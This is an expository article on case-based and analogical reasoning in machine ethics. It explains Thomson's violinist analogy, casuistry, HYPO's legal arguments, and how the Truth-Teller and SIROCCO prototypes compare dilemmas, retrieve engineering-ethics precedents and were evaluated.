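# Reasoning by Analogy in Machine Ethics Prototypes

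## Reasoning from cases in ethics, and why programs adopted it

Researchers in machine ethics, a field between computer science and moral philosophy, try to build programs and robots that weigh ethical considerations when they act or give advice. Most of the systems so far apply moral rules or calculate which action has the best consequences. A few instead compare a new moral problem with similar ones that people have already judged, and use those judgments to suggest what might hold of the new one. Inferring something about one case from its likeness to another is called analogical reasoning. Judges, priests, doctors and philosophers reasoned this way long before anyone tried to program it, and the early programs borrowed from them.

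### An argument from analogy

Judith Jarvis Thomson's essay "A Defense of Abortion" (1971) contains one of the best-known analogies in modern moral philosophy. The reader imagines waking up in bed next to an unconscious violinist with a fatal kidney ailment. The Society of Music Lovers has kidnapped the reader, who alone has the right blood type, and plugged the violinist's circulation into the reader's kidneys. The violinist will recover in nine months, but he will die if the reader unplugs him sooner. Thomson expected most people to agree that staying would be very kind but that nobody has a duty to stay.

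The closest real counterpart is a pregnancy that results from rape. Thomson granted, for the sake of argument, that a foetus is a person with a right to life. The violinist has that right too, but it does not entitle him to use someone else's kidneys. She argued that, by the same reasoning, a right to life does not by itself entitle the foetus to use the woman's body.

In the vocabulary of the research on analogy, the violinist story is the source case, the one with a verdict already attached, and the pregnancy is the target case, the one that still needs a verdict. A mapping pairs off the people, actions and relations of the two:

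| Source case | Target case |
|---|---|
| The kidnapped person | The pregnant woman |
| The violinist | The foetus |
| The kidnapping | The rape |
| Nine months' use of the kidneys | Nine months' use of the body |
| Unplugging the violinist, who dies | Ending the pregnancy, so that the foetus dies |

The source statement that the kidnapped person may unplug the violinist has no counterpart in the target yet. Replacing each of its elements with the matching element of the target gives the statement that the woman may end the pregnancy. This is a candidate inference, a statement that the mapping suggests may hold of the target because its counterpart is true of the source.

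It remains only a candidate, because a critic can agree with Thomson about the violinist and still reject the conclusion about abortion. The violinist is a stranger, while the foetus is the woman's own offspring. Unplugging the violinist looks like withholding aid, while some methods of abortion look more like killing. When the pregnancy follows consensual sex, nothing in the target corresponds to the kidnapping, and Thomson added further stories to address this. Foetuses also differ from the violinist in being unable to play the violin, but nobody objects to the analogy on that ground. Only some similarities and differences bear on the verdict, and the table doesn't show which. A similarity is relevant if it bears on the verdict, and a program that reasons by analogy needs some way to find the relevant ones.

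### Casuistry and the case-based reasoning cycle

Thomson used a single invented case, but the tradition of casuistry uses many, judging hard cases by comparing them with cases whose verdict is clear. It goes back to Aristotle and flourished between about 1550 and 1650, when Jesuit priests relied on it in hearing confessions. Blaise Pascal's *Provincial Letters* (1656–57) accused them of using it to excuse wealthy sinners, and the word became an insult. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin defended the method in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), arguing that the problem had been its misuse, and it has since come into use in medical and professional ethics.

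A casuist begins by arranging cases around clear ones, or paradigms. In cases of deception, a car dealer who hides a fault in the brakes plainly does wrong, while a neighbour who lies to a violent man about where his wife is hiding plainly does not. If a family asks a doctor to keep a grim prognosis from a patient until after his daughter's wedding, the doctor resembles the neighbour in wanting to protect someone. But the doctor would be deceiving the same person the lie is meant to protect, and the patient relies on the doctor for the truth much as the buyer relies on the dealer. Those differences bring the case closer to the dealer's. It would move back towards the neighbour's if the patient had asked to hear no bad news before the wedding. The casuist reaches a verdict by placing the case among the paradigms, without first having a general theory of when deception is wrong.

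Computer scientists developed a similar method, case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by retrieving and adapting solutions to similar past problems. It grew out of work on memory by Roger Schank and his students at Yale University in the early 1980s. One of the first systems in industrial use, Lockheed's CLAVIER, planned how to lay out composite parts for baking in a large oven. The standard description of the technique has four steps. For a task like CLAVIER's, the program first retrieves an earlier layout for a similar batch from its case library, the stored collection of source cases. It then reuses that layout, swapping in the new parts where they differ. The operators bake the batch and revise the layout if something comes out badly. Finally, the program retains the corrected layout as a new case.

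Revising is the weak step in ethics, because no test of a moral verdict is comparable to checking whether a baked part is sound. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field, observe that there is a fact about whether a picture shows a particular animal, while anyone who tests an ethical machine must first choose a standard. Public opinion varies between cultures, experts in ethics disagree with one another, and the law doesn't cover most everyday questions. They also think this difficulty matters less in practice than it might seem, since people broadly agree about how to behave in many ordinary settings. Still, if a program stores a case with a mistaken verdict, that case becomes a precedent, a source case whose decision counts as a reason for deciding later cases the same way, and there is no defective part to reveal the mistake.

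The best-known ethics prototypes, Truth-Teller and SIROCCO, avoid the problem because, according to Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) in *Computational Machine Ethics*, neither reaches an ethical conclusion of its own. Truth-Teller compares two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth, and SIROCCO retrieves past cases and provisions of professional codes that may bear on a problem in engineering ethics. Zhong and colleagues describe SIROCCO as an example of interpretive case-based reasoning, in which past cases help someone assess a situation. CLAVIER's cases, by contrast, supplied a plan to carry out.

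### Why researchers chose cases

The most developed argument for the method comes from Bruce McLaren, who built SIROCCO. In *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, McLaren (2003) argues that ethical principles are abstract and open-textured, and that defining them in general terms precise enough for deduction is difficult or impossible. An open-textured term has clear instances but no boundary that a definition could fix in advance. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park, which clearly covers cars but may or may not cover bicycles or roller skates. Professional ethics has many such terms. Suppose that a rule obliges engineers to put public safety first, and that an engineer learns of a defect that will probably never hurt anyone. To deduce that she must report it, a program needs the premise that this defect endangers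 public safety in the sense of the rule. The rule does not supply that premise, and it is what the engineer and her employer disagree about.

McLaren noticed that when experts justify a decision in a particular case, they often tie a principle to specific facts of that case. Enough of these links together form an extensional definition, which defines a principle by the cases to which people have applied it. He built SIROCCO to test whether such links help a program predict which principles and cases are relevant to a new problem.

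Programmers can't easily rely on ethical theory either. McLaren's *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2006) notes that philosophers have proposed virtue theory, respect for persons, several kinds of utilitarianism and lists of duties that can override one another, but have never agreed on which is best. Even a programmer who picked one would need simplifying assumptions and subjective interpretation to make it computable. G. E. Moore thought the unfinished state of ethics was a reason to postpone casuistry. His *Principia Ethica* (1903) called casuistry the goal of ethical inquiry, but said that nobody could safely attempt it until that inquiry was complete. McLaren in effect replies that people have to make decisions before then.

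These arguments weaken the case for deduction more than they support analogy. "Similar in the relevant respects" is also an open-textured phrase, and two people who disagree about utilitarianism may well disagree about which cases resemble each other. The way practitioners reason supports the use of cases more directly. *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* describes law and practical ethics as "weak analytic domains", where reasoners have no formal proofs, and suggests that comparison with paradigm, hypothetical or past cases helps them decide. Truth-Teller's developers looked to philosophers' accounts of casuistry in medicine for ideas about how a program should compare cases. They also wanted the program to combine abstract knowledge of reasons and principles with close attention to context, rather than rely on cases alone.

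Psychological research gave a separate reason to use analogy. Blass and Forbus (2015), in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, start from evidence that people often judge an action almost instantly and justify the judgment afterwards, and that they acquire moral rules from their culture, partly through stories. Children hear both that killing is wrong and why, and on this account they learn right from wrong by comparing the many stories they hear. Because people can make analogical comparisons without being aware of it, Blass and Forbus consider analogy a promising model of moral judgment. They also worry that hand-written rules can be brittle and can contradict one another, whereas people still make consistent decisions.

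The evidence about speed is suggestive at best. People can apply a well-learned rule quickly and without noticing, so quick judgments fit rule-following as well as they fit analogy. The evidence about stories seems stronger because it concerns where the rules come from, which a program that only receives finished rules does not model. Blass and Forbus's own system extends MoralDM, an earlier program that combined explicit moral rules with comparison to solved cases. It still uses a small amount of rule-based reasoning to prepare each dilemma before the comparison starts.

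Cases also appeal to designers because a retrieved case can serve as an explanation. Truth-Teller prints its comparison of two dilemmas in readable language. According to Zhong and colleagues, the output gives the reasons for telling the truth or withholding it that the dilemmas share, along with those that apply only to one or more strongly to one, so a user can dispute them. Tolmeijer and colleagues found explanations in nearly 35% of the systems they reviewed, but in all three of those that rely on case-based reasoning alone. They did not credit MoralDM with any. Using a source case evidently does not produce an explanation unless the designers also show the case to the user and say why it is relevant.

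### Between deduction and statistical learning

The doctor and the wedding show how the method differs from its two main rivals. A deductive program would hold a rule, perhaps that doctors must not deceive patients, and a list of exceptions. It would check whether the facts satisfy the rule's conditions and derive the answer. Zhong and colleagues credit logic-based systems with being transparent and traceable, but note that someone has to write all the relevant information into a formal language by hand. Many case-based programs also require this work, since a program that compares the structure of two dilemmas needs both in a suitable format. However, their designers don't have to state every exception in advance.

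A system based on statistical learning would instead train on many examples, each with a label such as "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and adjust its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. It generalises during training, before anyone has asked about the wedding. A case-based program stores its cases whole and generalises only when it receives a question, by finding what the new case has in common with a stored one, so it can point to the case behind its answer. A trained network ordinarily cannot do this.

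Reasoning from cases may also need less data. Neuroscience News' *Making Computers Reason and Learn by Analogy* reports that software from Kenneth Forbus's group can learn from a handful of stories to decide moral problems as people do in psychological experiments. The claim covers only narrow laboratory material (Blass and Forbus tested their system on eight dilemmas), so it is little guide to how well a small library of stories would work in ordinary life.

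The surveys classify case-based reasoning differently, and each classification fits part of what the programs do. Both surveys divide systems into top-down ones, which start from a theory or other human knowledge, and bottom-up ones, which start from examples. Tolmeijer and colleagues put case-based reasoning mostly on the top-down side, because people have put their knowledge into the cases. Zhong and colleagues call it bottom-up, because it works from examples, though without learning.

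The method also doesn't commit a designer to a moral theory. It is clearly close to particularism, the view that no universal principle settles what is right and that each situation needs its own assessment. Tolmeijer and colleagues say that case-based methods are among those that come closest to implementing this view, but they classify only one of the case-using systems they reviewed, Truth-Teller, as particularist. They classify SIROCCO as a system of duties, MoralDM as a mixture in which duties take precedence over consequences, and a 2008 system by Atkinson and colleagues as consequentialist.

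### How common these systems are

The 2020 survey found only those four. Tolmeijer and colleagues searched eight databases, followed up related work until they found nothing new, and ended with 49 papers describing 48 machines. Three papers used case-based reasoning alone and one, on MoralDM, combined it with rules. Together they make up about 8% of the total. Logical reasoning was by far the most common technique. The count of papers on analogy would be somewhat higher under other criteria, because the survey included only one paper per author for similar systems and excluded models of human moral judgment that lacked an implementable description.

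Five years later, Zhong and colleagues listed only Truth-Teller and SIROCCO under case-based reasoning and called the approach noticeably outdated. They attributed this to the rise of machine learning, which also works from examples and appears to scale better. Their survey aims to be representative, not exhaustive, so the short list is weak evidence of how many programs used the method. Still, the two surveys together leave little doubt that case-based reasoning has always been a minority method.

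The few programs that reason from cases have been tested comparatively well. More than half of the papers in the 2020 survey reported no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios. Researchers tested Truth-Teller and SIROCCO against expert judgment, and MoralDM against the answers of ordinary people. Of the four programs, only the system by Atkinson and colleagues had nothing beyond an informal check.

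### Advising, modelling and deciding

Whether experts or ordinary people set the standard for a program depends on what the program is for. *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011), a book chapter with the same title as McLaren's earlier article, opens with the question of how machines can support, or even replace, human ethical reasoning. Truth-Teller and SIROCCO are clearly meant to support it. They give a person material to think with, and they succeed if a competent judge finds it relevant and reasonably complete. Tolmeijer and colleagues recommend more research on this kind of support, partly because people may more readily accept a machine that helps with a moral decision than one that takes it over.

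MoralDM has a different purpose, which is to model human judgment. Blass and Forbus, who continued the work, therefore treat as correct whatever answer most participants gave in the original psychological study. This is the right standard for a model of what people think, because such a model should reproduce the majority's answer even if that answer is morally mistaken. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *Computational ethics*, also distinguish engineering ethical AI systems from describing human moral judgment in computational terms, although they want researchers to pursue both together.

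Some of the same researchers also hope that machines will eventually make their own moral decisions by analogy. Blass (2016), in *Interactive Learning and Analogical Chaining for Moral and Commonsense Reasoning*, proposed a model that would let autonomous agents learn an individual's moral norms through interaction. The 2015 paper had argued that people will trust machines in high-stakes settings such as highway driving only if the machines learn and reason about morality as people do. When a machine acts on its own answers, agreement with human judgment is no longer enough to count as success, because other people bear the results. Blass and Forbus, in the supplement to *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, want machines to follow their owners' norms, except that criminals and psychopaths should not be able to program them to harm others. A machine that learned only from its owner's cases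 could not work out that exception for itself, so someone else would have to decide whose cases it may learn from.

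## How Truth-Teller and SIROCCO compare and retrieve past cases

Truth-Teller and SIROCCO grew out of research on legal argument. Bruce McLaren developed both with Kevin Ashley, who had already built HYPO, a program that uses decided court cases to produce arguments about trade secrets. HYPO describes each case by features that favour one side or the other, compares cases on those features, and gives the user the resulting arguments without declaring a winner. The ethics programs work in much the same way but use different features.

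### HYPO's precedents and counterarguments

Anglo-American judges have to decide similar cases similarly, but the doctrine of precedent does not define similarity. Rissland, Ashley and Branting (2006), in *Case-based reasoning and law*, add that similarity can depend on a person's viewpoint and desired outcome. HYPO deals with this through dimensions. A dimension consists of a common pattern of facts that lawyers can use to approach a dispute, and knowledge of which changes in those facts help each side. In trade secrets law, one dimension is how often the plaintiff voluntarily disclosed the secret. Other things being equal, each disclosure helps the defendant.

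An invented dispute shows how the program works. A company sues a rival for copying the design of a valve. The company kept its drawings locked up, and the drawings saved the rival a year of work, but the company had also shown them to five outsiders. Three dimensions apply: security measures, competitive advantage and disclosure. HYPO looks in its library for cases to which at least one of the three also applies, and might find these:

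| Precedent | Dimensions shared with the valve dispute | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Case A | Security measures, competitive advantage | Plaintiff |
| Case B | Disclosure (30 outsiders) | Defendant |
| Case C | Security measures, competitive advantage, disclosure (200 outsiders) | Defendant |

HYPO then ranks the precedents by how "on point" they are. One precedent is more on point than another if it shares every dimension that the other shares with the dispute, and at least one more. Case C is therefore more on point than either A or B. HYPO doesn't rank A against B, even though A shares two dimensions and B only one, because B's dimension isn't one of A's two. HYPO therefore doesn't have to assume that all dimensions weigh the same. It stores the ranking in a diagram called a claim lattice, with the dispute at the top and the most on-point cases directly below it.

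The argument has three turns, so the developers call it "3-ply". HYPO first argues for the plaintiff by citing Case A, where another careful company won against a rival that had gained an advantage. It then responds for the defendant by pointing out that the plaintiff in Case A had disclosed nothing, and by citing Case C, a more on-point precedent that the defendant won. Finally, it rebuts for the plaintiff by distinguishing Case C, where 200 outsiders had seen the secret, from the current case, where only five have. HYPO can make this last reply because its dimensions capture the extent of disclosure, whereas a program that recorded only whether disclosure had occurred would treat the two cases as alike.

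HYPO also varies the facts of a case to show which changes would affect the argument. In *Modelling Legal Argument*, Ashley (1988) ran it on a real dispute, Crown v. Kawneer, and on a hypothetical version in which the plaintiff had restricted its disclosures. A lawyer can use such variations to prepare in case damaging facts emerge or a helpful one is lost.

Ashley compared HYPO's arguments with the courts' opinions in four trade secrets disputes and judged that the program did well beside the judges and attorneys. The test was small, and Ashley was judging his own program. Karl Branting ran a more rigorous test of GREBE, a later legal program that combined rules with cases. According to Rissland and colleagues, a legal expert graded analyses by GREBE and by law students without knowing which was which, and GREBE's compared favourably.

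Neither test measured whether the programs picked the right winner. Ashley thought that the law offers "no right answers", only arguments for competing interpretations of the cases, so he could leave the outcome open, though the legal scholar Cass Sunstein later objected that HYPO cannot determine which similarities should matter. Truth-Teller's developers faced the same problem and dealt with it by recording people's reasons.

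### What Truth-Teller knows about a dilemma

McLaren and Ashley based Truth-Teller's comparisons of dilemmas about honesty partly on a five-step procedure for casuistry proposed by the medical ethicist Carson Strong. A person facing a moral problem first identifies the relevant principles and the duties of each role, then the possible courses of action, and then the morally relevant ways in which cases of this type differ. The fourth step is to find, for each course of action, a paradigm case in which it would be justified, and the fifth is to ask which paradigm the problem most resembles. Truth-Teller does only the kind of comparison needed for the fifth step.

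The main example in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* concerns Victor and Terry. Victor, a young lawyer whose client needs a complex transaction of a kind he has never handled, must decide whether to tell the client that he is inexperienced. Terry coaches a children's baseball team, discovers halfway through the season that the star player, Sammie, is three months over the age limit, and must decide whether to ignore this.

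The program cannot read either story. Someone first has to encode who must decide whether to tell the truth, who would hear it, who else the decision affects, and how these people are related. Truth-Teller has a hierarchy of about 80 relationships, in which specific ones such as attorney and client fall under abstract ones such as high trust or authority. The encoder also lists the possible actions and the reasons for each. Victor and Terry have the following reasons:

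| Person | Action | Reason | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victor | Tell | Build goodwill for the future | Victor |
| Victor | Tell | Avoid an unknown future harm | The client |
| Victor | Tell | Give a consumer relevant information | The client |
| Victor | Tell | Disclose professional inexperience | The client |
| Victor | Keep silent | Make money | Victor |
| Victor | Keep silent | Improve his professional standing | Victor |
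| Terry | Tell | Show children an example of honesty | Sammie and the players on both sides |
| Terry | Tell | Uphold the rules of the game | Players on other teams |
| Terry | Keep silent | Keep a competitive advantage | Terry, Sammie and the team |
| Terry | Keep silent | Spare Sammie distress | Sammie |

Every reason belongs to a second hierarchy with four general reasons at the top: fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm. McLaren and Ashley based this hierarchy on the philosopher Sissela Bok's book *Lying*. The encoding also records how critical the consequences are, whether the reason is altruistic, and whether an ethical principle supports it. The encoder therefore does much of the moral judging before the program starts. If the encoder had left out Victor's inexperience as a reason to speak, the program could not have added it later.

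### From aligned reasons to a written comparison

The program first aligns the two cases by pairing identical actions, such as telling the truth, and looking for matching reasons behind them. Victor's duty to disclose his inexperience differs from Terry's duty to uphold the rules of baseball, but both fall under fairness, so the program matches them at that level. It also matches Victor's money and professional standing with Terry's competitive advantage, as ways of producing benefit. Terry's wish to set an example for children has no counterpart in Victor's case, so the program marks it as a distinction.

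Truth-Teller then qualifies the reasons by working out what makes each one stronger or weaker. Victor's duty to disclose his inexperience gets high ratings for trust and duty, because clients depend on their lawyers. Terry's duty to players on other teams gets average ratings for both. The two reasons are otherwise equal, since both are altruistic, both are supported by a principle, and neither involves especially critical consequences.

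Truth-Teller treats one reason as stronger than another if its consequences are more critical, or if it has a better rating on at least one of trust, duty, altruism and principle and a worse rating on none of them. Victor's reason rates better on trust and duty and the same on the rest, so it is stronger. Like HYPO's ranking, the second criterion avoids trading one quality off against another.

The two parts of the definition can conflict if taken literally. For example, a reason to warn a stranger about faulty brakes is more critical than a reason to tell a close friend about a minor mistake, but the second reason involves more trust. If the two reasons are otherwise alike, each is stronger than the other under the definition. The problem doesn't arise with Victor and Terry because their matched reasons are equally critical.

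The program next chooses which similarities and differences to present, a phase that McLaren and Ashley call marshalling. It places the pair of dilemmas in one of five categories. Two dilemmas can be comparable because they share reasons on both sides, or because both have critical consequences. A third category covers pairs that share reasons for only one of the two actions. Dilemmas can also be incomparable, because they share no reasons for the same action or because their stakes are too different. Victor and Terry share abstract reasons both for speaking and for keeping silent, so the program treats their dilemmas as comparable and begins with the similarities.

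The final phase turns this material into prose. A network of possible sentence types determines the order of the sentences, and each category uses a different part of the network. The text about Victor and Terry first describes their shared reasons and then gives two opposing arguments. The first is that Victor may have the stronger case for telling the truth because of the trust between lawyer and client. The second is that Terry may have the stronger case because children will learn from the example, the team's advantage is probably small, and all of Terry's reasons for honesty are principled and altruistic.

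In its argument for Terry, Truth-Teller oddly treats Victor's hope of goodwill as a weakness because it is selfish, even though it gives him a reason to tell the truth. A selfish motive may make Victor less admirable, but it doesn't reduce the client's claim to know. If Victor stopped caring about goodwill, this objection would disappear, but his duty to the client would be the same. Truth-Teller seems here to use the quality of someone's motives as a measure of how strong the case for an action is.

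The comparison also omits two of the encoded reasons: the future harm that Victor's client might avoid and the distress that disclosure might cause Sammie. Including either would have strengthened the argument that honesty has more support in Victor's case, so the printed text gives a slightly lopsided view of the two dilemmas.

Truth-Teller's comparison changes when Victor is paired with Josh, who meets a man he recognises as a murderer. The man asks where his ex-wife lives. The program first states that a life is at stake in Josh's case. It then describes the dilemmas as difficult to compare and does not argue that either Victor or Josh has the stronger case for telling the truth. McLaren and Ashley use this contrast to show that the program is sensitive to context. The result is sensible, but it depends on someone having already encoded Josh's reasons as critical.

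### How ethicists graded Truth-Teller

McLaren and Ashley asked five ethics experts to grade the output as they would grade short answers from undergraduates. In the first experiment the experts read 20 comparisons that the program had written for random pairs of cases, along with two written by people, a graduate student in medical ethics and a law professor. They knew that some texts came from a computer but not which ones or how many. In the second experiment they read five comparisons of Victor's case with different cases and graded all five as a set. The scale ran from 1 to 10, and the mean grades were as follows:

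| Texts | Reasonableness | Completeness | Sensitivity to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 by Truth-Teller, random pairs | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 2 by people | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| 5 by Truth-Teller about Victor, graded as a set | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

The human average combines two texts with very different scores. One received a mean of 9 for reasonableness and 8.8 on each of the other scales, so the other averaged roughly 7.4, 6.6 and 6.8. Two of the program's 20 comparisons scored higher than that weaker text on all three scales. McLaren and Ashley found this encouraging, but they acknowledged that two human texts were too few and that the people and the program had compared different pairs of cases. Some pairs may have been easier to discuss.

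The higher grades for the five comparisons about Victor are hard to interpret. McLaren and Ashley thought that the experts could more easily see the program adapting when one case stayed the same. This is plausible, but the experts also gave a single grade to the whole set, which may have made them more lenient. The panel wasn't entirely independent either, since it included Carson Strong, whose procedure had helped inspire the project.

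The experts' comments are more informative than the averages. Several objected that the program treated the facts of each story as fixed and never generated "what if" questions. HYPO could vary the facts, so Truth-Teller lost a useful ability in the move from law to ethics. The experts also tended to question the abstract matches. One doubted whether making money and improving one's professional status had anything interesting in common as examples of "producing benefit". McLaren and Ashley wondered whether people usually look for exact matches when they think about ethical dilemmas.

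That complaint applies to more than the wording of one comparison, because almost any two reasons will match at a high enough level of a hierarchy, and the person who builds the hierarchy decides which level that is. CATO, a descendant of HYPO that teaches law students to argue, has a similar hierarchy of legal reasons. Rissland and colleagues explain that CATO could use it to interpret the same cases differently depending on which side it was arguing for. This helps an advocate, but for someone trying to decide honestly, it means that an abstract match shows at most that the two cases could support the same argument.

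On average, the five experts found Truth-Teller's comparisons moderately reasonable, but they rated most of them below what an educated person could write. Rissland and colleagues describe the program's explanations as comparable to those of undergraduates, but the experiment does not establish this because none of the texts came from undergraduates.

### An ethics board's decisions as a case library

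Truth-Teller needs a person to choose both cases, but someone with a real dilemma may not know which precedent to choose. SIROCCO (System for Intelligent Retrieval of Operationalized Cases and COdes) finds the precedents itself. McLaren and Ashley intended it for engineers and students who have a new case to analyse (*Case Representation, Acquisition, and Retrieval in SIROCCO*, 1999).

The cases come from the Board of Ethical Review of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American professional body. The board has published opinions on ethical problems in engineering since 1958, and NSPE's *Easy Access to Everything Ethics* (2020) put the total at more than 600. An opinion normally describes the facts, poses one or more questions, lists and discusses provisions of the society's code of ethics, and reaches a conclusion. The board often discusses its earlier decisions too.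 Few other areas of ethics have such a long public record of cases with published reasoning.

Two of the board's cases illustrate how SIROCCO works. In Case 89-7, the owner of an old apartment building hires an engineer to check its structure before a sale. The engineer agrees to keep his report confidential. The structure turns out to be sound, but the owner tells him about electrical and mechanical defects that violate the applicable codes. The engineer realises that the defects could injure the occupants and tells the owner so, but he does not tell the authorities. The board concluded that his silence was unethical.

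In Case 90-5, tenants are suing the owner of their building over defects that affect their use of it. The owner's attorney hires an engineer as an expert witness, and the engineer discovers structural defects that he considers an immediate threat to the tenants' safety. The lawsuit doesn't mention these defects. The attorney tells the engineer he must keep the information confidential, and the engineer complies.

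The engineers' code requires them to hold public safety paramount and forbids them to reveal a client's information without consent, except where the law or the code requires it. Neither provision mentions apartment buildings, attorneys or defects outside an engineer's specialty. Case 89-7 partly fills this gap by linking the safety provision to specific facts: an engineer knows of a danger to occupants, has promised confidentiality and reports the danger only to the client. The next opinion that relies on the provision links it to another set of facts. These links make up the provision's extensional definition.

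After studying hundreds of such opinions, McLaren and Ashley (2000) hypothesised in *Assessing Relevance with Extensionally Defined Principles and Cases* that their explanations define principles in this way over time. They call this process operationalisation because it turns an abstract instruction into something people can apply to facts. Past cases acquire meaning in the same way. If the board later cites Case 89-7 because a client demanded confidentiality, that citation helps show what Case 89-7 is a precedent for.

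Defining a principle by listing the cases where the board applied it leaves open how far the principle extends to new cases. If the listed cases involve danger to occupants or tenants, for example, someone still has to decide whether the principle also covers an engineer who learns of a danger to the client's own employees. SIROCCO finds close matches and leaves the user to judge them.

### Coding the facts as events

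SIROCCO, like Truth-Teller, cannot process ordinary prose, so people translate each case into what McLaren and Ashley describe as a limited but expressive language. Each entry states one fact in a standard form, such as one person hiring another or withholding information from another. The entries are in chronological order, and the coder marks the event whose ethics the board had to judge. McLaren and Ashley also built a web tool for entering cases, partly so that different coders would describe similar events in similar terms.

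A simplified coding of the two building cases might look like this:

| Case 89-7 (source case) | Case 90-5 (target case) |
|---|---|
| 1. The owner hires the engineer | 1. The attorney hires the engineer |
| 2. The engineer agrees to confidentiality | 2. The engineer discovers a danger to the tenants |
| 3. The engineer learns of a danger to the occupants | 3. The engineer informs the attorney |
| 4. The engineer informs the owner | 4. The attorney demands confidentiality |
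| 5. The engineer does not inform the authorities (the questioned act) | 5. The engineer does not inform the tenants or the authorities (the questioned act) |

The order of events can matter. In the source case, the engineer promised confidentiality before he knew of any danger, while in the target case, the attorney demanded it after the engineer knew of the danger. Someone might think that breaking a promise is worse than ignoring a demand, which would make reporting easier to justify in the target case. A list of keywords such as "confidential" and "danger" would not show this difference.

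### Retrieving a case in two stages

The structural comparison of two cases takes a lot of computation, so SIROCCO doesn't perform it on the whole library. It first makes a quick selection by looking at the kinds of facts that each case contains. A simple way to do this is to count how often each kind of fact occurs in the target and in a source case, multiply the two counts for each kind, and add up the results:

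score(T, S) = Σ nᵢ(T) × nᵢ(S)

Here nᵢ(T) is the number of facts of kind i in the target case, and nᵢ(S) is the number in the source case. The coded versions of 90-5 and 89-7 each contain one hiring, one discovery of danger, one warning, one commitment or demand about confidentiality and one failure to inform, so the score is 5. A case about misleading advertising might share only the hiring and score 1. The program keeps only the cases with the highest scores.

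This first stage is quick because it ignores who did what to whom. If the owner had discovered the danger and the engineer had demanded secrecy, the counts would be the same but the moral problem would be quite different. The first stage can also discard a useful precedent if a coder has described it in unusual terms, and no later stage would recover it. McLaren and Ashley therefore tested this stage on its own, including how sensitive it was to small variations in how a case was described.

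The second stage looks for a consistent mapping between the target and each remaining source case. If the owner in Case 89-7 corresponds to one person in Case 90-5, he must correspond to that person throughout. The right match isn't obvious, because two people in the target case share the owner's role. The landlord owns the building, but the attorney hires the engineer, receives the warning and demands confidentiality.

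SIROCCO uses A* search to find a good mapping without trying every combination. A* is a general method for finding the cheapest way to complete a task that has many possible steps. For each partial solution n, it calculates

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of the steps so far and h(n) is an estimate of the cost of finishing. It always extends the partial solution with the lowest total. If h never overestimates the remaining cost, the first complete solution that A* selects is guaranteed to be a cheapest one.

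Suppose that a mapping gets one penalty point for every relation in the source case that has no counterpart in the target, and one for every event that would have to move to put the two sequences in the same order. (These penalties are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.) If the owner in 89-7 corresponds to the attorney in 90-5, only his ownership of the building has no counterpart, so g is 1. If he corresponds to the landlord, the hiring, the confidentiality and the warning have no counterparts, so g is 3. With the most optimistic estimate, h is 0 for both, and the totals are 1 and 3.

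A* therefore continues with the attorney. It pairs the engineers with each other, the buildings with each other, and the occupants with the tenants. Everything fits except the timing of confidentiality, which adds one point for a total of 2. The search can stop there because the alternative already has 3 points and further steps can't lower that total. In a real case with more people and events, avoiding such unpromising alternatives saves a great deal of work.

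A* finds the lowest-cost mapping, which may not be the morally best one, because the costs someone has assigned contain assumptions about relevance. The cost function in the example gives equal weight to ownership and a broken sequence of events, but an engineer might think that neither matters, or that the attorney's claim about the law is decisive.

### From a match to suggestions

Finally, the program decides which provisions and cases to suggest. It checks whether the facts that led the board to cite a provision in a past case have counterparts in the target case. In 89-7, the safety provision is linked to the engineer's knowledge of the danger and his failure to report it. Both facts have counterparts in 90-5, so the provision is a good candidate. The confidentiality provision is a candidate for a similar reason. Case 89-7 is also worth suggesting, and a case the board discussed in the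 89-7 opinion may be worth adding.

In some explanations, the board states that one provision overrides another under certain facts. SIROCCO can suggest this and cite the case where the board resolved the conflict. For Case 90-5, a useful set of suggestions would contain both the safety and confidentiality provisions, Case 89-7, and a note that the board put safety first in that case. The engineer would then have most of the material for an argument, including the attorney's side.

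SIROCCO offers suggestions but does not judge whether the engineer in Case 90-5 acted ethically. The board found that concealing the defects was unethical. A user could accept every suggestion and still argue that an attorney's instruction during a lawsuit is different from an owner's request before a sale.

### Testing SIROCCO against the board's citations

McLaren tested SIROCCO's predictions against the board's opinions, which cite provisions and past cases. Precision and recall are the usual measures for such a task. Precision is the share of the program's suggestions that the board cited, and recall is the share of the board's citations that the program suggested. If the board cites four provisions and the program suggests eight, including three of those four, precision is 3/8 and recall is 3/4.

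In the most informative test, an ablation experiment, McLaren compared the full program with a version that did not use the links between citations and facts. The full program predicted relevant provisions and cases better. Because both versions belonged to the same system, this is fairly direct evidence that the board's past applications of a principle help to identify where it is relevant again. Rissland and colleagues also take the experiment to show that past decisions help to specify what general principles mean.

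SIROCCO also outperformed a program that searched the full text of the opinions, but some of its advantage may have come from human preparation of the cases. The text program worked with the words of a case, while SIROCCO worked with a version in which a person had already identified the main events and put them in a standard form. A coder who has read the board's opinion could also unintentionally emphasise the facts that the board found important. The ablation test is less vulnerable to this criticism, at least if both versions used the same coded facts.

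The board's citations are also an imperfect standard. The engineers' code repeats the duty to protect public safety in more than one section, so a program can suggest the right duty but miss the exact provision the board cited. The board may also leave out a useful precedent. Counting every difference as an error would therefore make the program look worse than it is. But a program that predicted every citation correctly would still reproduce the board's oversights, because the test doesn't evaluate whether the board chose well.

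SIROCCO could therefore get a high score by finding much of what the board considered relevant, without being able to decide the case. Both sides in a dispute about confidentiality, for example, may agree on every relevant provision but disagree about which should prevail.

### Leaving the decision to people

SIROCCO could have gone on to predict verdicts, since the board publishes those too. Ashley's legal research did this with a method his student Stefanie Brüninghaus developed, which divides a lawsuit into issues, predicts who should win each one, and combines the results into a predicted outcome. McLaren instead designed his ethics programs to give people information and leave the decision to them.

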